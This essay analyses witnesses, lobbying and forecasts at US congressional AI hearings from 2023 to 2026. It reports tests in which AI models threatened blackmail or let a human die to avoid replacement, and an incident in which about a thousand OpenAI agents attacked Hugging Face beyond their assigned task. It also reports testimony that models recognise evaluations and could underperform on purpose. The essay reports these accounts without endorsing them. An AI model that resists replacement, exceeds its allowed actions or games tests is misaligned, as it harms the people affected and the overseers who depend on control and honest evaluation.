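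Leach describes the participants as overwhelmingly from the technology industry and puts industry's share at "ten of sixteen". The study's appendix lists all 21 witnesses, and industry's share of that list depends heavily on who counts as industry.

| Who counts as industry | Witnesses | Share of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Those Leach labels only as tech industry | 8 | 38% |
| Also those labelled as tech industry and another field | 11 | 52% |
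| Also those labelled as formerly tech industry | 13 | 62% |

The second row adds Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal who had signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. The third adds William Saunders, who had left OpenAI before testifying. Both know the industry well, but neither testified for a company. On the strictest count, the industry was still the largest group, and it supplied two of the three witnesses at both the first hearing and the third. No witness came from a labour union, and only one worked in government.

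Leach found that company witnesses and senators shared three ideas about AI: that its benefits will be enormous, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies have to build it so that American values prevail over China's. In Leach's view, these ideas limit which policies senators consider. If the benefits are enormous, present harms look acceptable. If AI is inevitable, there is no point in discussing whether to slow it down, and if regulation helps China, strict rules look unpatriotic. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen."

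Leach also noticed that senators dropped the witnesses' caveats. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the first hearing that AI might one day help to cure cancer but that current systems could not. At the second hearing, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Leach's observation may be the study's most useful one on calibration, but one example cannot show how often senators drop caveats, and Blumenthal may have got the idea elsewhere.

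The evidence that senators took these ideas from industry is weaker. Leach quotes Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, saying that the AI genie is out of the bottle, and then Senator Cory Booker using the same image, but Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third. Senator Chris Coons also made his remark about Chinese AI at the first hearing, while the company witness Leach quotes warning against Chinese-style regulation spoke at the fifth. Senators and executives may both have been repeating ideas that were already common in Washington. Leach gives examples but no counts, so it is hard to tell how dominant the three ideas were.

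The senators did hear stronger proposals. At the third hearing, the law professor Woodrow Hartzog argued for banning some uses of AI, including emotion recognition and predictive policing, according to the Brennan Center's *Senate AI Hearings Highlight Increased Need for Regulation*. Blumenthal's remark about a pause was also a forecast, so it does not show whether he thought a pause was a bad policy. The study therefore provides some evidence about which policies senators found realistic, but does not show that the choice of witnesses was the reason.

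### Is talk of powerful AI just hype?

Leach argues more broadly, drawing on the linguist Emily Bender, that claims about powerful AI are mostly hype that benefits AI companies. Vague promises about the future help to excuse present harms, such as scams and the environmental damage from data centres. Companies use the success of narrow tools, such as software that reads X-rays, to justify building general systems that may never work as promised. And if a technology seems unprecedented, legislators may believe that only its makers understand it well enough to say how to regulate it.

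This is a good reason not to rely on a chief executive's word. If company leaders would call AI powerful whether or not it was, then hearing them say so should neither raise nor lower a legislator's estimate. A critic needs evidence about the technology to conclude that the claims are false, and that part of Leach's argument is less convincing now than when Leach made it.

AI has solved a Millennium Prize Problem for which there was no human solution to copy. This counts against Leach's claims that AI models copy and do not learn, and that they reflect existing knowledge and creativity without producing any. Altman's statement that AI might one day make new discoveries, which Leach treats as speculation, has come true in mathematics. Leach also repeats Bender's prediction that the technology will never live up to its billing, which looks much less plausible than it did.

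Other parts of the critique do not depend on what AI can do. A few companies control most of the computing power, AI may benefit some people and harm others, and a cure for cancer has been promised but not delivered. If anything, more capable AI makes it more important that legislators hear from people who do not work for those companies.

The usual reply to the hype argument is that many of those who warn about AI have nothing to sell. Stuart Russell, who testified at the second hearing, is a professor at Berkeley. Saunders gave up a job at OpenAI. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared computing's Turing Award with Bengio, left Google in 2023 and said he wanted to speak freely about the dangers. Former employees may still own shares, and a professor can gain fame or research grants by warning about AI, but it is hard to think these people are promoting AI companies.

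One incident suggests that a financial interest can also lead people to play down the risk. In late 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine closed "Insight Forums" on AI. He opened the eighth by asking 17 participants to give their probability of an AI catastrophe in 30 seconds or less, and several said zero. According to *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (Miller, 2023), Russell said that the zeros "coincided almost perfectly with the people who have a financial interest". This is the recollection of one participant, who was on the other side of the argument. But if a financial interest can explain both alarm and reassurance, knowing that a witness has one does little to show which is correct.

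### Access behind closed doors

The guest lists of those forums leaned toward industry, as witness lists at many public hearings do. Chief executives of technology companies dominated the first forum, according to the Brennan Center. Of the 127 people who attended the first seven, 13 came from labour unions. The ninth, on national security, had 21 guests, and Miller counted two civil society groups and one union as the counterweight to technology and defence companies. The guest lists are also a poor guide to how many legislators heard the discussion, since only two senators besides the four hosts attended any part of the eighth forum, on catastrophic risk.

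Private meetings usually leave less of a public record. The British government does publish lists of its ministers' meetings. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, co-written by lgonza, uses these lists to count who discussed AI with ministers between October 2024 and December 2025. At the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which leads on AI policy, the post reports 314 AI-related meetings, about five a week, with 8.7 industry voices for every voice from outside industry. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings, more than the 28 for everyone outside industry.

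The members of Torchbearer Community who wrote the post had an interest in the result. Some ControlAI staff helped to found their group, and the post argues that donors should give ControlAI more money to brief parliamentarians on extinction risk. ControlAI commented on the draft. The writers disclose all this, and they point out that ministers have ordinary reasons to meet companies.

The ratio also depends on how meetings are counted. The official list has a row for each organisation, so the minister Peter Kyle's talks on 6 January 2025 about a single government plan fill three rows, for Anthropic, AMD and Microsoft (DSIT (2025) gives the same purpose for each). In July 2025 seven civil society groups, including the professional body BCS, attended one roundtable with the AI minister. If the post counted them as a single voice, counting all seven would raise the non-industry total from 28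 to 34 and lower the ratio from 8.7 to about 7.2, which would still be a large imbalance.

"Industry" is also a broad category. According to DSIT (2026), a minister met Universal Music Group in October 2025 about AI and copyright, an issue on which a music company may want the opposite of what an AI developer wants.

The lists cannot show how much influence anyone had, because they give only one line on the purpose of each meeting and don't record what anyone said. When someone asked for the briefings and notes from several of Kyle's meetings with technology companies in 2024, the department took two months and released only part of the material, as DSIT's *Response* (2025) records. The count also leaves out ordinary MPs, who do not have to disclose their meetings. They may hear from a very different mix of people, since ControlAI has briefed far more parliamentarians than ministers.

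### Money from companies

American companies have to report what they spend on lobbying the federal government, but not which staffers their lobbyists met. OpenAI and Anthropic together spent a record $3.17 million in the second quarter of 2026 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*). Over the first half of the year, OpenAI's spending nearly doubled and Anthropic's nearly tripled, while Google's and Microsoft's stayed about level at $6.5 million and $5 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which summarises a Financial Times report. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). The increase coincided with criticism of the industry from both parties and the prospect of tighter regulation (POGO, *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*).

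AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). That is about thirty times what OpenAI and Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in the first half of the year, although it came from more donors. The Campaign Legal Center sees these donations as an attempt to buy influence over regulation. The total doesn't show whether the donors agree on what the regulation should be.

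Companies also have technical expertise that legislators need. The legal paper *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that policymakers who know they don't understand a technology turn to those who do, and that in AI these are often the dominant companies. Companies could use this advantage by giving officials large amounts of technical evidence.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, analysed 2,664 written comments that companies, universities and others sent to American federal agencies about AI rules. Among comments of equal length, those from universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as those from businesses, and those from trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited 1.7 times as many. Citation counts are a poor measure of quality, and companies may present their evidence elsewhere. Still,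 a company witness may not bring the best-documented case.

Citing one's own work is common everywhere. Tran and colleagues found that 38 organisations accounted for more than half of all self-citations, and that more of these organisations were civil society groups than businesses.

### Money from philanthropists

Sceptics of extinction risk raise a similar concern about those who worry about it. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, was backing an organisation that paid the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The foundation had long treated catastrophic risk from AI as a priority. A fellow in a senator's office can help choose witnesses and draft questions, which may matter more than five minutes of testimony.

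Leach also points readers to a Politico article on the $665 million in cryptocurrency that funds the Future of Life Institute, which organised the open letter calling for a pause. Such funding can be harder to see when a witness has an academic title. Helen Toner, for example, testified at the sixth Senate hearing as a member of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which began in 2019 with a large grant from Open Philanthropy.

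A foundation doesn't profit if Congress regulates AI, so its conflict of interest is different from a company's. By funding people who already worry about extinction, it can increase how often legislators hear about that risk relative to fraud or discrimination, without telling anyone what to say. If five groups with the same funder make the same argument, a legislator has less evidence than five independent groups would provide. This doesn't show that the fellows gave bad advice. Congressional offices are short of staff who understand AI, and without outside money many offices would probably have relied more on company lobbyists.

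### AI as an adviser

Policymakers also consult AI itself. The consultancy Penta Group surveyed 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff in Congress, the administration and federal agencies. Of these, 27% said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025, which puts AI level with experts and web searches, according to Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers*. About 60% use AI at least once a day, most often for background research. Daily use is more common among Republicans (69%) than Democrats (57%), and 13% of Democrats avoid AI entirely, compared with 5% of Republicans.

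The survey relies on people's own accounts of what influences them on policy in general, and it combines legislators with agency officials, who may work quite differently. Still, a staffer preparing for a hearing on AI may well begin by asking a chatbot made by one of the companies the hearing is about. In the House that chatbot is usually OpenAI's, since ChatGPT accounts for about 90% of the AI spending visible in House records (Stan (2026), in *Congress spends 88% of its AI budget on ChatGPT*). Neither the survey nor the spending records can show whether its answers favour OpenAI. A cautious staffer could put the same question to models from competing companies and check the sources they give, though models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

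### Checking a witness list

A staffer or journalist can check a witness list in about an hour. For example, the witnesses at the third Senate hearing that Leach studied, in September 2023, were Dally of Nvidia, Microsoft president Brad Smith, and law professor Hartzog.

The first step in assessing witnesses is to check their interests. This means identifying each witness's employer, the employer's main funders, and any shares or consulting work, then asking who would gain if Congress followed the witness's advice. According to the Congressional Research Service, the House requires witnesses from outside government to submit a CV and a list of recent federal grants. These may not reveal which company or foundation pays for their work. At the 2023 hearing, two of the three witnesses worked for companies that the proposed rules would affect. An interest is a reason to check a witness's claim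 against another source, but the claim may still be true.

A reader can assess a witness list by writing down the main questions the hearing is supposed to answer and noting which witness can answer each from their own work. Hartzog could speak with authority about law. The obvious expert on what AI systems can do was Dally, whose company sells the chips they run on, so no independent scientist was there to dispute a technical claim.

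The next step is to check whether someone on the panel holds each position in the main disagreements among specialists. Hartzog's call for bans gave the senators a real policy dispute, but the panel had no comparable dispute about how dangerous AI might become. Each party's staff may not know the other side's evidence. Tran and colleagues cite research on congressional committees and think tanks which found that only 5% of the scientific papers these groups cited were cited by both political sides. If the panel has one witness from each camp, a survey figure in the background memo can show members how large the camps are.

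Who is missing from a witness list also matters, particularly among the people a mistake would harm. The 2023 panel had no one speaking for workers, consumers or victims of AI-enabled fraud. It also lacked independent science, but a panel is best judged as part of its whole series of hearings. Bengio and Russell had testified at the previous hearing and could have supplied that science, though only to members who attended or read the transcript.

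A balanced witness list can still be a poor one if the committee has no clear purpose or no time to think about what it hears. In *Good Evidence*, a study of British select committees, Geddes (2023) recommends that committees decide why they want evidence, draw it from diverse sources, and leave enough time to analyse it. When it is too late to change the panel, a staffer can ask one of the missing specialists which claim in the written statements they would most want to challenge, then give a member a question based on the answer.

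## What witnesses have emphasised since 2023

In May 2023 Sam Altman told senators that companies like OpenAI should need a licence to develop the most powerful AI systems. Two years later he told a different Senate committee that requiring government approval in advance would be "disastrous". Few other witnesses changed position as much, but the main subject of the hearings changed several times.

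| Year | Risks that got most attention | Main requests |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Disinformation, biological weapons, loss of control | A licensing agency, safety tests, outside audits |
| 2024 | Companies pursuing human-level AI with weak safety work and security | Transparency, outside audits, protection for whistleblowers |
| 2025 | Falling behind China, then loss of control | Export controls on chips, faster construction, federal testing |
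| 2026 | AI systems taking over AI research | Access for investigators, less computing power for AI research |

The committees that held the hearings explain part of this. One Senate Judiciary subcommittee held the 2023 and 2024 hearings, and its chair, Richard Blumenthal, wanted to write rules for AI. One of the 2025 hearings had the subtitle "Why U.S. AI Must Lead", so its witnesses had to talk about China even if other things worried them more. The 2026 row covers only one witness.

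### May 2023: a company asks for regulation

The Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I* (2024), records that Blumenthal opened the first hearing by playing a clone of his voice reading a statement written by ChatGPT. The demonstration showed that voice fraud was possible, but it was not evidence about whether AI could one day escape human control.

Altman said that the benefits of OpenAI's products so far "vastly outweigh the risks", but that more powerful models would need government intervention. When Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three reforms in plain English, Altman named three. A new agency would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. Models would have to pass specific tests before release, such as whether they can copy themselves and escape from the company's computers. Independent experts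 would then audit the results. Altman wanted licensing for future systems approaching human-level AI, and agreed that existing ones did not need it.

Kennedy had less patience with Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. When she began with transparency and governance, he interrupted to ask what she meant by transparency, who would govern, and what the rules would be. When Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University, proposed a safety review like the one for new medicines, Kennedy answered "There you go", but added that he was not sure he agreed. A witness who offers a general principle may use up the available time explaining it before a senator has a specific proposal to disagree with.

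Altman was much less specific about the danger. Blumenthal read out Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind. Altman talked about jobs in his reply. After Marcus pointed out that Altman had still not named his worst fear, Altman said that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world" and that if the technology went wrong, it could go "quite wrong". He gave no mechanism, date or probability. The clearest statement of his views on extinction was therefore the earlier one that Blumenthal quoted.

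Marcus stressed manipulation and unreliability. He described a chatbot that had falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment, citing a newspaper article that did not exist, and another that had coached a user claiming to be 13 on how to hide from her parents a trip with a 31-year-old man. Legislators can check such cases, but a few examples don't show how often AI systems fail. Marcus asked for a cabinet-level agency and perhaps an international body for AI safety, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN. He thought AI would eventually replace a large fraction of jobs but said nobody knew whether this would take 10 years or 100, and he put human-level AI at "maybe" 50 years away.

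Montgomery opposed a new agency because she thought existing regulators could act on real risks immediately and a new body might delay them. She wanted Congress to regulate uses of AI according to their risk, rather than the underlying technology. Her company sells to businesses and depends on their trust, which she called its "license to operate". Her reasons are respectable and fit her main concerns, which were bias, deception and misinformation. Senator Mazie Hirono objected that the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud, so a regulator who looks only at intended uses may miss what a general system can do. Montgomery's approach works better for an AI system that screens job applicants than for one that answers any question.

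### July 2023: biology and loss of control

The witnesses in July were Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Blumenthal told them that people kept calling AI "scary" and that the image of a machine out of control held people's attention. The transcript, in another volume of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), contains the most detailed discussion of catastrophic risk in the 2023 hearings.

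Amodei divided the risks into short-term ones such as bias and misinformation, medium-term ones from misuse, and long-term ones from autonomous systems. He spent his five minutes on the medium term. Making a biological weapon requires some knowledge that is not in textbooks or on Google, which helps to prevent attacks. Anthropic had worked with biosecurity experts for six months and found that existing AI tools could supply some of the missing steps, "albeit incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from this, Amodei saw a "substantial risk" that in two to three years AI would be able to supply all of them, so that many more people could carry out large-scale attacks. A senator could reasonably have believed Anthropic's test results but doubted this forecast, which assumes that progress would continue at a similar rate.

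Bengio worried most about losing control of AI that surpasses humans. He told the senators that he and other leading researchers had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, and now believed it could be "within a few years or decades". He said the shorter end of that range, about five years, worried him because preparations would take longer. Amodei thought truly autonomous models might come not much later than the biological danger. Russell said many researchers saw human-level AI on the horizon, but he gave no date in his opening statement.

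Blumenthal then summed up their views on superhuman AI: "I think all of you agree we're not decades away." He said it was "perhaps just a couple of years away". Bengio answered that there was a lot of uncertainty and that it could be a few years or "a couple of decades". Blumenthal had left out the longer end of Bengio's range. Leach had noticed a similar omission, of a caveat about curing cancer, but this time the witness was still in the room and could correct it.

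Witnesses can make the same kind of mistake. Bengio told the subcommittee that, as Altman had said, the technology could go "terribly wrong", but Altman had said "quite wrong" in May. Bengio also said that by his calculations good regulation could reduce the probability of a rogue AI "by maybe a factor of 100". He did not give the probability before or after the reduction, or explain the calculation in his answer. A fall from 10% to 0.1% and a fall from 0.1% to 0.001% both fit his statement, but would justify very different amounts of spending.

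Russell's argument about control was that developers train AI systems to pursue objectives, and a badly specified objective can do harm even when the system achieves it. His example was social media algorithms, which companies trained to maximise clicks and which, he said, learned to manipulate users. He considered language models worse because they learn by imitating people and nobody knows what objectives they have picked up. The social media example is evidence that companies can deploy a system with a harmful objective, but it does not show that a more capable system would resist correction, which the fear of losing control depends on.

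All three witnesses wanted outside testing. Amodei also asked for tighter control of the chip supply chain and money for the science of measuring AI systems. Bengio wanted the world to spend at least as much on safety as on making AI more capable, and proposed several secure laboratories, supervised by more than one country, to develop defences against rogue AI. Russell asked for a kill switch that operators would have to use if a system broke into other computers or copied itself, and for the compulsory recall of systems that break the rules. A recalled system could not return to the market until the company had proved that the fault would never recur, which would give companies a strong reason to find out how their products work.

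Russell also denied that safety conflicts with innovation, since an AI system that harms people "is simply not good AI". This is true of systems that would do harm, but a regulator cannot know in advance which those are, so a strict test will also delay some harmless ones. People who stress innovation worry about the size of that delay, which Russell's definition does not eliminate.

### Science fiction

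In September 2023 Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, dismissed other witnesses' worst fear, telling the subcommittee that "uncontrollable general AI is science fiction," according to PYMNTS's *US Senators Admit Tech Oversight Failures, Pledge Stronger Approach With AI*. He argued that people create the models on which AI systems run, and that companies can build powerful tools responsibly. He added that no company or country controls a chokepoint in AI development. If so, strict American rules could not stop development elsewhere.

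The first argument is weak because people can make a thing without being able to predict or control it. Russell had told the same subcommittee two months earlier that developers build language models by adjusting billions or trillions of numbers, and that the models' internal workings "remain a mystery". The second argument is factual, and Amodei had contradicted it in July, when he described bottlenecks running from chip-making equipment to chips. Nvidia sells those chips and would lose business if Congress treated them as a chokepoint, which is a reason to seek a second opinion on the supply chain from someone who doesn't sell chips.

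Microsoft took a different position at the same hearing. Smith (2023), in *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*, called the framework proposed by Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley "a strong and positive step". Their proposal included a licensing system run by an independent body, and legal liability for harm. Blumenthal had noted in July that Microsoft used the term "safety brakes" for a requirement that operators be able to shut an AI system down. Asking for this requirement suggests that Microsoft considered losing control of a system a real possibility, though it need not have expected a catastrophe.

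### September 2024: people who had left

A year later the subcommittee invited people who had worked inside AI companies or helped to govern them. Hendrix (2024), in *Transcript*, lists four witnesses, including Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google. The two from OpenAI were Helen Toner, who had left its board after the November 2023 dispute over Altman's dismissal, and William Saunders, who had worked on its technical staff for three years.

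The main subject of *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (Toner, 2024) was the gap between companies and policymakers. Toner said people in Washington often dismissed talk of human-level AI as science fiction or marketing. Inside the companies it was "an entirely serious goal", which many staff thought achievable within 10 or 20 years and some within one to three. Her evidence was her time on the board, her contacts in the industry and statements its leaders had made elsewhere. Amodei, for example, had put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at between 10% and 25%, a figure that was not in his opening statement to the senators in 2023. This is evidence of what insiders believe. Toner wrote that experts "disagree wildly" about whether they are right.

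Toner was unusually plain about not knowing how long the country had to prepare for AI smarter than humans, or how hard it would be to control. She therefore argued for measures that would help under almost any forecast: transparency rules, independent audits, research on measuring AI, protection for whistleblowers, more technical staff in government, and clearer rules on liability. Companies often said that the science was too young for regulation, and Toner replied that they kept building more capable systems with that same young science. Her case for these measures holds even for someone who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely, so long as the measures are cheap. She called them "light-touch" but did not estimate their cost.

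Toner also answered the argument that regulation would let China take the lead in AI. She had lived in Beijing and studied Chinese AI, and she considered China "far from being poised to overtake the United States". China already regulated AI, and its economy faced serious problems. Russell had said something similar in July 2023, after visiting Chinese research institutions.

In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), Saunders thought it "plausible" that a company could, in as little as three years, build AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. As evidence of rapid progress, he cited OpenAI's newest model, which had gone from failing to qualify for an international computer science competition to winning a gold medal. He had trained for the same competition for years at school. He said the model was also the first to show steps towards a biological weapons risk,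 because it could help experts plan to reproduce a known threat.

The most useful part of Saunders's testimony was about security. He said that for long periods, weaknesses at OpenAI would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass access controls and steal its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. He had worked there, and an investigator could compare his account with the company's records. His three-year estimate had no such backing. A staffer could have asked OpenAI for documents about the security weaknesses and asked other forecasters about the estimate.

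Saunders asked for outside testing before and after release, a clear government contact for employees with concerns, and legal protection for those who use it. He attached a letter he had signed with other current and former employees of AI companies. It explained that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal conduct, while many of the dangers in AI development are not yet against any law. An employee who reports that a company skipped a safety test may have no protection, because no law requires the test.

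### What Altman wanted in 2025

On 8 May 2025 Altman testified again, this time to the Senate Commerce Committee at a hearing on winning the AI race. He asked for faster construction of data centres and power supplies, and preferred a light set of federal rules to different laws in every state. When the chair, Ted Cruz, asked about a heavy-handed, European-style approval process, Altman said it would be disastrous.

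The wording of the questions explains some of the difference. In 2023 Senator Lindsey Graham had asked Altman about an agency "more nimble and smarter than Congress", and Altman was enthusiastic. Cruz described something slow and foreign. Altman had also proposed licensing only models above a certain level of capability, which is consistent with opposing approval for every AI product. Still, requiring a licence before a powerful model can be released is a form of advance approval, and Altman did not repeat the request in 2025.

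Political and commercial conditions had changed too. Republicans now controlled Congress, Chinese competition was stronger, and OpenAI was trying to build far more data centres. In 2023 a licence could have burdened smaller rivals, but by 2025 OpenAI could have lost its own position through delay. The testimony does not show which of these mattered to Altman. By September 2026 he had changed his stated position again. According to Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, he had joined Amodei and Elon Musk in agreeing on the need to "pace the frontier", or slow the development of the most capable systems. Legislators who took his requests as a measure of the danger would have had to conclude that it fell between 2023 and 2025 and then rose. The requests more likely followed the company's circumstances.

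### June 2025: two races with China

*Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, records a hearing at which all three witnesses wanted the United States to stay ahead of China, but for different reasons.

Thomas Mahnken, who runs a defence think tank, argued that China would use AI to control its population, while American companies would use it to help individuals do more. He thought the United States could lose its lead by letting China steal its innovations or by letting fear slow its own progress. Mahnken accepted that AI could do harm and that government sometimes has to regulate, but he complained that so much of the discussion was about what might go wrong. He also called it difficult, if not impossible, to predict how the competition would develop. If it can't be predicted, no one can be sure that a safety rule would make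 the United States lose.

Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, told the committee that there were two races. One was the familiar contest for economic and military advantage. He described the other, towards superintelligence, as "humanity against time", because people might lose control of a superintelligence whichever country built it. He wanted to win the first race through deregulation, faster military adoption of AI and tighter controls on chips. Smugglers had taken an estimated 100,000 chips into China in the previous year. For the second race, he asked Congress to set up a classified programme to measure the risk of losing control. If uncontrollable systems seemed close, he would consider a narrow dialogue with China about safeguards.

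Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also put winning first but called it "necessary, but not sufficient". As evidence on loss of control, he described an experiment in which researchers placed the company's most advanced model in a fictional firm. They let it read emails implying that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. In some runs the model threatened to reveal the affair. Clark said that models from every major developer behaved similarly in tests, that the situation was extreme, and that nobody had yet seen such behaviour in the real world.

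The committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, had opened with a clip from *The Matrix*, a film in which machines rule over humans. He later asked about another experiment, in which a model could let a human character die to avoid being replaced. He asked Clark to confirm that the AI "chose to save itself and, essentially, kill the human". Clark answered that researchers put models in extreme situations and that the models "sometimes" act in ways that need study. Krishnamoorthi said, "So the answer is yes", and Clark replied, "Correct." Clark had given the caveats twice by then, but a short clip of the exchange would show only Clark agreeing that an AI had killed someone. A witness in that position can include the main caveat in the same sentence as the yes, for example by saying "Yes, in a made-up test, some of the time."

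The witnesses all favoured export controls, so they disagreed less than their emphasis suggests. Amodei had argued in 2023 that keeping advanced chips from rivals would give the United States "enough breathing room" to impose strict safety standards on its own companies. Beall said the American lead could survive some caution at home if China slowed down too. Mahnken agreed that controls were important but warned that they would not be enough, because China would improve anyway. He said controls on nuclear technology had worked well because the materials and knowledge were well defined and few people had them.

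Krishnamoorthi showed a chart of Nvidia's revenue rising to new highs after the government restricted its exports. This counts against the idea that the controls would ruin the company, though its revenue might have risen further without them.

Members also asked whether Congress should stop states from regulating AI. Beall agreed that thousands of state bills would slow companies down, but he did not want to leave a regulatory gap. He said light regulation of nuclear power had contributed to an accident, and the public reaction then led to rules so heavy that the country lost much of the technology's benefit. He argued that moderate federal rules on AI could prevent a similar reaction. This argument for regulation comes from someone who wants faster progress, and a legislator who cares mainly about innovation may find it more persuasive than a warning about extinction.

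### September 2026: AI that does AI research

On 30 September 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, testified to the Senate Subcommittee on Disaster Management, District of Columbia, and Census, which Hawley now chaired. Kokotajlo had resigned from OpenAI partly because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly. Others from inside the industry also gave warnings that month.

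Kokotajlo told the senators that AI already writes almost all the code at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, and that these companies are starting to train AI to do the rest of the research as well. He guessed that there was "about 50% chance by end of 2028" that they would succeed in building AI systems that can carry out the whole process of AI research and development. He thinks automated research would lead towards superintelligence and catastrophe, but he gave no probability for either in his spoken statement. Someone who reports the figure as "a 50% chance of losing control by 2028" has skipped at least two steps that many experts dispute.

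Kokotajlo's main evidence was an incident earlier in the year, when about a thousand AI agents from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He said the agents knew that the attack was outside their assigned task and had reasonable scores on tests of whether they would behave as intended. He added that a company could run hundreds of times as many agents after automating its research. Humans would then be like a board of directors, relying on explanations that AI had written. The real incident is better evidence than Clark's fictional company because nobody designed it to bring out bad behaviour. But it was one kind of failure in one company's systems, and the claim that larger groups of more capable agents would fail in worse ways is still a forecast.

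The incident also bears on the testing that earlier witnesses had requested. Amodei said in 2023 that without testing "we're blind", and nearly every witness since then had asked for tests of some kind. Kokotajlo argued that such tests are losing their value. AI systems increasingly recognise when they are being evaluated, and their written reasoning, which researchers have used to follow what they are doing, is becoming less informative. He expected behaviour in tests soon to provide "almost no evidence" about behaviour in new situations. That is probably too strong in general. Tests of whether a model knows how to make a weapon may remain more informative than tests of whether it would disobey, although a model that recognises a test could also do badly on purpose. Even if he is only partly right, a law that relies only on testing before release would give less protection than senators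 expected in 2023.

Kokotajlo asked for much more openness. METR, an independent evaluator, had been able to study only one of several incidents, with six days on the premises. He also asked for computing power to be moved away from automating AI research. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of their computing power for research and development, and suggested about 10% instead, as an example. The rest could go to safety research and cheaper services for customers.

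A percentage is an awkward limit for fast-growing companies. If a company's total computing power grew fivefold, 10% of it would equal all the computing power the company now uses for research, and the slowdown would be over. Kokotajlo himself offered a better check. He said that if the companies really slow down, the trend lines of progress towards automated research will bend downwards. Someone outside the companies would need the data to see this, so his second request would be hard to enforce without the first.

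### Which forecasts held

Several of the dates that witnesses gave have now passed or are about to.

| Who, and when | Forecast | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus, May 2023 | Human-level AI in "maybe" 50 years | About 2073 | Open |
| Amodei, July 2023 | Substantial risk that AI could supply all the missing steps for biological attacks | July 2025 to July 2026 | Partly borne out |
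| Insiders cited by Toner, September 2024 | Human-level AI, on the shortest estimates | September 2025 to September 2027 | One-year estimate wrong, the rest open |
| Saunders, September 2024 | Human-level AI plausible | From September 2027 | Open |
| Clark, June 2025 | "Powerful AI" could be buildable | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Partly borne out |
| Kokotajlo, September 2026 | 50% chance that AI does all AI research | End of 2028 | Open |

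Amodei was right that the biological risk from AI would grow. Saunders reported the first signs of it in 2024, and in May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. But helping an expert with a plan is much less than supplying every missing step to many more people, and no large attack of this kind is publicly known. The absence of an attack is only weak evidence against Amodei's warning, because he was describing what would happen if nothing restrained AI systems, and companies have since added restraints. His phrase "substantial risk" is also too vague to score as right or wrong.

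Witnesses at each of the first two hearings expected AI disinformation in the 2024 election. It appeared in January 2024, when voters in New Hampshire received calls in a cloned version of President Biden's voice telling them not to vote in the primary. None of the witnesses had said how many votes such disinformation would change, so that part of their concern cannot be checked.

The early warnings about AI agents have proved the most accurate, though the witnesses gave no dates. Marcus said in May 2023 that he was frightened by Auto-GPT, a program that let a language model act on the internet by itself, and he expected security problems that would be hard to predict. Amodei thought in July that such programs were not yet effective but were "a taste of the future". Russell proposed a kill switch for systems that break into other computers, which is what the agents at Hugging Face did three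 years later. Dally's remark about science fiction looks less convincing after that incident, but the incident does not refute it, because he was speaking of general AI that nobody can control, and people regained control of these agents.

Russell said in 2023 that Chinese developers had mostly built copies that were not nearly as good as the American originals. By June 2025, Krishnamoorthi was describing a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek as a rival to ChatGPT. Toner's narrower claim, that China was far from overtaking the United States, has held up better. At the 2025 hearing, the committee's chair, John Moolenaar, still put the United States ahead in talent, research and infrastructure, but warned that its lead was under "relentless pressure".

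Clark's forecast is harder to judge because he changed it during the hearing. In his opening statement, he said powerful AI "could be buildable" by late 2026 or early 2027. When he answered questions, he gave the end of 2026 as when "we expect truly transformative technology to arrive". A 20% chance would justify the first statement, but the second suggests more than 50%. His definition of powerful AI, "a country of geniuses in a data center", does not help much either. AI has since solved mathematical problems that no one had been able to solve, as a country of geniuses might. But in September Kokotajlo described the companies as only starting to train AI for the whole research process, and AI's effects on the economy were still small. Clark's supporters and critics can both claim to have been right, which would have been harder if he had named a test for whether powerful AI had arrived.

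Kokotajlo's forecast is the only one in the table with both a probability and a date. He gives a 50% chance that AI will carry out all AI research by the end of 2028, so his Brier score will be 0.25 whatever happens, and this one forecast can't show whether he is well calibrated. It can still help a legislator choose between him and a sceptic who gives the same event a 5% chance. The result will favour Kokotajlo by 10 to 1 if the event happens, but will favour the sceptic by only 1.9 to 1 if it doesn't.

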